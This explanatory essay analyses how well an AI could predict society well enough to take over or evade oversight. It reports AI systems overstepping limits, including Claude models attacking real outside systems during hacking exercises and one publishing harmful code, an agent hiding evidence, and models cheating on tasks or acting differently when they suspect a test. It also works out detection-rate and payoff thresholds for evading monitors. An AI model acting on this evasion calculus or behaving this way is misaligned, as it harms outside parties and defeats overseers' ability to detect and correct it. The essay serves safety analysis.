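Trying again also works badly if people have changed their behavior since the first attempt. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model of the economy may fail as soon as a government uses it to make policy, because people's habits depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the patterns the model had learned. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

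For example, suppose that

unemployment = 5% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years people have expected 2% inflation. The records show that unemployment falls by half a point for each extra point of inflation, so the government's model predicts that 6% inflation will reduce unemployment from 5% to 3%. The policy works until people notice and begin to expect 6%. Unemployment then returns to 5%, but inflation stays at 6%. The old data were correct, but they described people who hadn't yet experienced this policy.

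Publishing a forecast can have the same effect. In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name performative prediction to cases in which a model's predictions change the outcomes it is trying to predict. Suppose that a traffic service publishes forecasts for a bridge, and that drivers respond so that

cars per day = 50 − s × (forecast − 50)

in thousands, where s measures how strongly they respond. A forecast of 50 comes true. If the service starts at 60 and afterwards always repeats the last number observed, the outcome depends on s. When s is 0.5, the traffic goes from 45 to 52.5 to 48.75 and settles at 50. When s is 1.5, it goes from 35 to 72.5 to 16.25, so retraining on the latest data makes the forecasts worse each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general version of this result, in which repeated retraining settles down if people's response is weak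 enough.

The drivers only want a clear road and don't care whether the forecast is right. People resisting an AI would have a reason to make its predictions fail, as Scriven's defiant chooser does. Financial markets are somewhere in between. AI Impacts suggests treating them as "anti-inductive", meaning that patterns tend to disappear as traders look for them and respond to them.

An AI that started to take control would therefore make its own training data less useful. But people have to notice a threat and agree on what to do before their behavior changes much. Until then, banks and emergency services will mostly follow their usual procedures, which an AI can learn from past records. This delay favors fast plans over slow ones, but it can be short. Nepal's prime minister resigned a day after the first protests of September 2025.

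People face the same difficulty when they predict AI. Their evidence comes from systems operating under existing rules, and new rules or training may change what the systems do. Neither side can rely on an old model of the other, so much depends on who first notices changes and can act on them. An AI can read new information and revise its plans very quickly. People have the advantage that many of them act separately, so the AI has to allow for responses that most of them never thought of.

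### Three ways an AI could gain control

How much foresight an AI needs depends on how it would gain control.

| Scenario | How far ahead the AI must predict | Can it recover from mistakes? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure | Days or weeks | Rarely, once people notice | A very large lead in ability |
| Long hidden plan | Years | Sometimes, while the plan stays secret | Continued secrecy and access |
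| Gradual handover of decisions | Hardly at all | Usually | People who keep delegating |

A sudden seizure of control by AI has become a prominent worry. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would make the decisions that matter, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible.

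A week later Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

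His estimates fit together reasonably well. A constant risk of 21% a year would add up to 50% over three years, and he thinks much of the risk lies beyond the first year. But the estimates could still be wrong, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Other specialists disagree about how soon such powerful systems will exist. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that rapidly accelerating progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both figures are for developing such AI, and a takeover would require more than that.

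*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a scenario Christiano described, in which AI agents gain effective control of the company that built them and copy themselves to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. The agents would not need to predict the next decade to do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as worrying most in the short term that AI systems are doing more and more of the work of developing AI, which could make them much more capable very quickly.

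Barak and Edelman's first step therefore doesn't hold in this scenario. They could still appeal to the fourth, since people would have AI tools of their own. But if progress is that fast, the most capable tools may be the systems people are trying to stop, or close copies of them, and older tools may be too weak to help.

But people can be hard to predict even over a short horizon. In August 1991 a group that included the head of the KGB and the Soviet defense minister tried to seize power in Moscow. They had troops, tanks and excellent information, and they needed to predict only the next few days. Crowds gathered to defend the Russian parliament, some units changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI that relied on people to carry out its orders would have the same problem. An AI might avoid it by using machines instead, but it would first have to gain control of enough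 of them.

Barak and Edelman's argument applies best to a long, hidden plan. They mention setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories in secret. An AI doing all this would have to anticipate elections, new technology and the decisions of people it had never observed. It would also have to plan for its own replacement, because companies release new models every few months. A ten-year plan would need the cooperation of many later systems, which would have different abilities and might have different goals.

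An AI could rely less on long-range prediction by having no detailed plan. It could behave well, collect whatever access people gave it, and wait for a good opportunity. It would then have to recognize the opportunity when it came, which is easier than predicting it years ahead. But its developers might retrain or replace it before then.

A gradual handover requires the least foresight from AI, because people hand over most of the control themselves. A company might let AI systems write its software, then choose its suppliers, then set its budget, with better results at each stage. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said that by then people would have no other options, and the system they had created could stop them from reversing the change. Nearly all the actors in the world would be AI systems that didn't want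 it reversed.

No AI has to plan this outcome, or even want it at the start, so the unpredictability of society offers little protection. It may even make things worse, because people also need foresight to know when to stop delegating. Barak and Edelman propose keeping AI as an adviser that must explain how each decision will improve something people can measure, such as revenue. That would preserve human control as long as people are willing to reject advice they can't check. But if such advice is usually right, a company that rejects it will lose business to competitors that follow it.

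## What unpredictability means for an AI evading oversight

An AI waiting for an opportunity to take control would have to avoid detection and correction. This takes less foresight than predicting a whole society, because an AI has relatively few overseers and much of their work is routine. But the AI could not learn everything it needed to know from past records.

An AI evading oversight would have to predict how people react to odd behavior. The same strange log entry might lead one engineer to restart a program and another to call in outside investigators, and people may later change their minds. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After six more weeks of study, it judged that the models themselves had behaved badly, and it arranged for the evaluation group METR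 to investigate independently.

The AI would also have to predict which detection methods people will invent after its training data end. Such a method might be as hard for it to foresee as the computer was for a forecaster in 1930. It could look for recent publications or work out some methods itself, but it could not be sure that it had thought of them all. Developers also keep records, so they can apply new methods to old behavior. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January that its first search had missed, and then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for others.

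### When an attempt would pay

Let W be the value that the AI places on success, L the value of being caught, and S the value of staying compliant. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. It pays only if this is more than S, which means that

p > (S − L) ÷ (W − L)

Suppose the AI values successful evasion at 100 (W), being caught at 0 (L) and complying at 60 (S). Evasion is then the better choice for it only if the chance of success exceeds 60%. If L is −100 instead, the threshold rises to 80%. If L is 0 and S is only 5, the threshold falls to 5%.

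In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) examined when such an attempt would make sense for an AI still in training. By scheming he means performing well in training to gain power later. He estimated a 25% chance that ordinary training methods would turn a model into a schemer if it was somewhat more capable than people, pursued goals, and understood its own situation.

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, but Carlsmith points out that seeking power has downsides and may not work. Many people would benefit from a billion dollars, yet few try to start a billion-dollar company. Scheming helps the AI only if several things go right. The AI's goals have to survive training, which keeps adjusting the model while it schemes. If it takes several generations before a model can escape, the later models have to share those goals. The escape or takeover then has to succeed,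 and soon enough for the AI to care about it. Afterwards the AI's goals must get a large enough share of the power, which is doubtful if many AIs with different goals are competing. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of all four is 41%, which is too low for the AI with a threshold of 60%.

Some goals would lead an AI to scheme even if it thought success highly unlikely. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It could make a dozen during training before its developers caught and modified it, but 10⁷⁰ after a takeover. An AI that wanted only one paperclip would have little reason to scheme.

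In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that an AI may object to what an attempt would require, such as lying. If these objections reduce the attempt's value to the AI by 10 whether or not it succeeds, the threshold in the first example rises from 60% to 70%. Developers can therefore make an attempt less attractive by limiting an AI's options and shaping its motivations, even if they do neither perfectly.

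Much of the older literature on AI risk assumes an AI so powerful that it could take over easily. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure, so it will attempt a takeover whenever it prefers a successful one to compliance. Human unpredictability would not deter it, because no likely human response would stop it. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid creating a single AI that powerful, but will find it much harder to avoid depending on the restraint of many powerful AIs at once.

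### Does uncertainty about detection deter?

An AI might behave well because it can't tell whether it would be caught. Even a low detection rate can be enough to deter a plan that takes many acts. If each act has an independent 2% chance of detection, the AI has only a 13% chance of remaining undetected after 100 acts. An AI that requires at least a 60% chance of remaining undetected would have to finish within 25 acts.

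That calculation assumes the AI knows the rate. Suppose instead that the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, depending on whether the overseers have a method that works on this kind of behavior. The average rate is then 5.05%, more than twice the earlier rate, but the AI has a 45% chance of remaining undetected after 100 acts.

| Number of acts | Undetected, if the rate is 2% | Undetected, if the rate is 5.05% | Undetected, if the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% |
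|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 67% |
| 30 | 55% | 21% | 51% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.6% | 45% |

Nearly all of the 45% comes from the possibility that the overseers have no method that works, in which case even a long series of acts will probably go unnoticed. An AI with a threshold of 40% would not attempt 100 acts if it knew the rate was 2%, but it would under this uncertainty. So making the rate harder to guess can make a long plan more attractive.

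Uncertainty does deter the AI when it concerns something that would defeat the whole plan. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that people will later find a way to detect any such act in old records, its 45% chance of success falls to about 23%. An apparent opportunity may also be a test. If the AI thinks this is 40% likely, its chance of success cannot be more than 60%. But these possibilities deter the AI only if it takes them into account. A careful AI would also allow for detection methods it hasn't thought of.

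### Reckless and mistaken attempts

The decision rule describes an AI that estimates its chances sensibly. Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explicitly assumes that the AI's estimates are at least fairly well calibrated. An AI that wrongly puts its chance of success at 80% may go ahead when the real chance is 5%. This overconfidence is plausible because the language models that Lee and colleagues tested greatly overestimated the chances of rare events.

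Training might even encourage such a mistake. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses a model that schemes because it wrongly believes that performing well in training will protect its goals. Because this belief improves the model's performance, training might reinforce it, even though training would change the model's goals anyway.

An AI may also know what its actions will cause and act anyway. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes being able to explain a consequence from giving it weight when acting. If an AI gives consequences no weight, L hardly affects its decision, and a higher risk of being caught will not stop it.

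A failed attempt can do serious harm, but it also warns people. Suppose that 20 AIs make attempts one after another, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64% if nobody learns from the failures, but only 5% if the first failure leads people to stop all the others.

### Models that misjudged their surroundings

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, provides some evidence of how models judge their own situation. It covers four incidents in which Claude models were supposed to practise hacking against fictional targets. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them, and they attacked real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code, which was installed on 15 outside computers.

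Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from other computers, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

Part of this gap is reasonable, because Mythos 5 had instructions describing an exercise and the copies saw each output without that context. If the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, an output that is twice as likely to come from the real internet should barely change them. But seven independent outputs of that kind should overturn them. (They count for less if one elaborate simulation could have produced them all.)

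Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model then raised the possibility that the target was real in 88% of cases, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet. In another test, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. This fits the idea that knowledge of consequences can lose influence during a long task.

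The four incidents are not examples of oversight evasion. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's assessment doesn't cover the UK AI Security Institute's test described earlier, in which an agent did hide evidence. The four incidents also don't show that Mythos 5 weighed its chances of being caught. What the model believed is uncertain, because its answers changed with the wording of the questions and the tools for interpreting its internal activity can mislead. All four incidents happened in hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

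A model that can't tell the real internet from a simulation might also fail to tell a real opportunity from a test. Newer models may be better at telling the difference, or at least pay more attention to it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The same sentence had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, from a couple of days' work, and the model was told about the test rather than having to notice it.

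Anthropic's audits measure whether models notice they are being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this awareness influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether it made the models' behavior better or worse. A model can also recognize a test but misunderstand it. OpenAI describes how a model might realize that a test is about safety but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

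### Reasoning about future training

To avoid correction, an AI would also have to predict how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model's reasoning in transcripts of standard tests occasionally covered how developers might use its outputs for training. The tests hadn't mentioned training or future models. In one example, GLM-5.3 reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later.

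Højmark and Newman think this reasoning probably developed as the model tried to work out what would earn a reward during training. It worries them because a model that faked good behavior in training to protect bad goals from change would need the same ability.

GLM-5.3 doesn't appear to have been doing that, since the goals it was protecting seem to have been ones it thought its developers wanted. N8 Programs (2026) reports in *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* that the model called resisting shutdown a pattern that training must not reinforce, and describes this and similar cases as "sparks of scheming" that fall short of actual scheming. The transcripts don't show that GLM-5.3 was right about how training would change it, or that its choices had any effect on later models. Considering that an action might be reinforced is much easier than predicting what a model will be like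 after millions of small adjustments.

### What overseers have to anticipate

Overseers face unpredictability too, because they must prepare for behavior that no AI has shown before. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had no test in which a hacking exercise gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has since added one, which should help catch the same failure if it recurs. Its search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious, but the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure. If overseers underestimate the next model's abilities, as forecasters have often done recently, they may not test for the right things.

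Uncertainty about detection also makes it harder to interpret a lack of alarms. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a model is regularly misbehaving, and no alarm goes off during its next 100 opportunities to do so. If they knew that each bad act had a 5.05% chance of detection, they could lower their estimate from 10% to 0.06%. If the detection rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, they can lower their estimate only to about 5%, even though the average rate is still 5.05%.

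Overseers can run an AI many times from the same starting point and change one thing, much as Music Lab ran several histories of the same songs. People studying revolutions can't rerun events this way, and an AI can't rerun its overseers to see how else they might have reacted. In one of the four incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the target was real. When Anthropic reran it from points in that transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

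Reruns are less informative when the model can tell they are simulated. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was fake. They were right this time, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.
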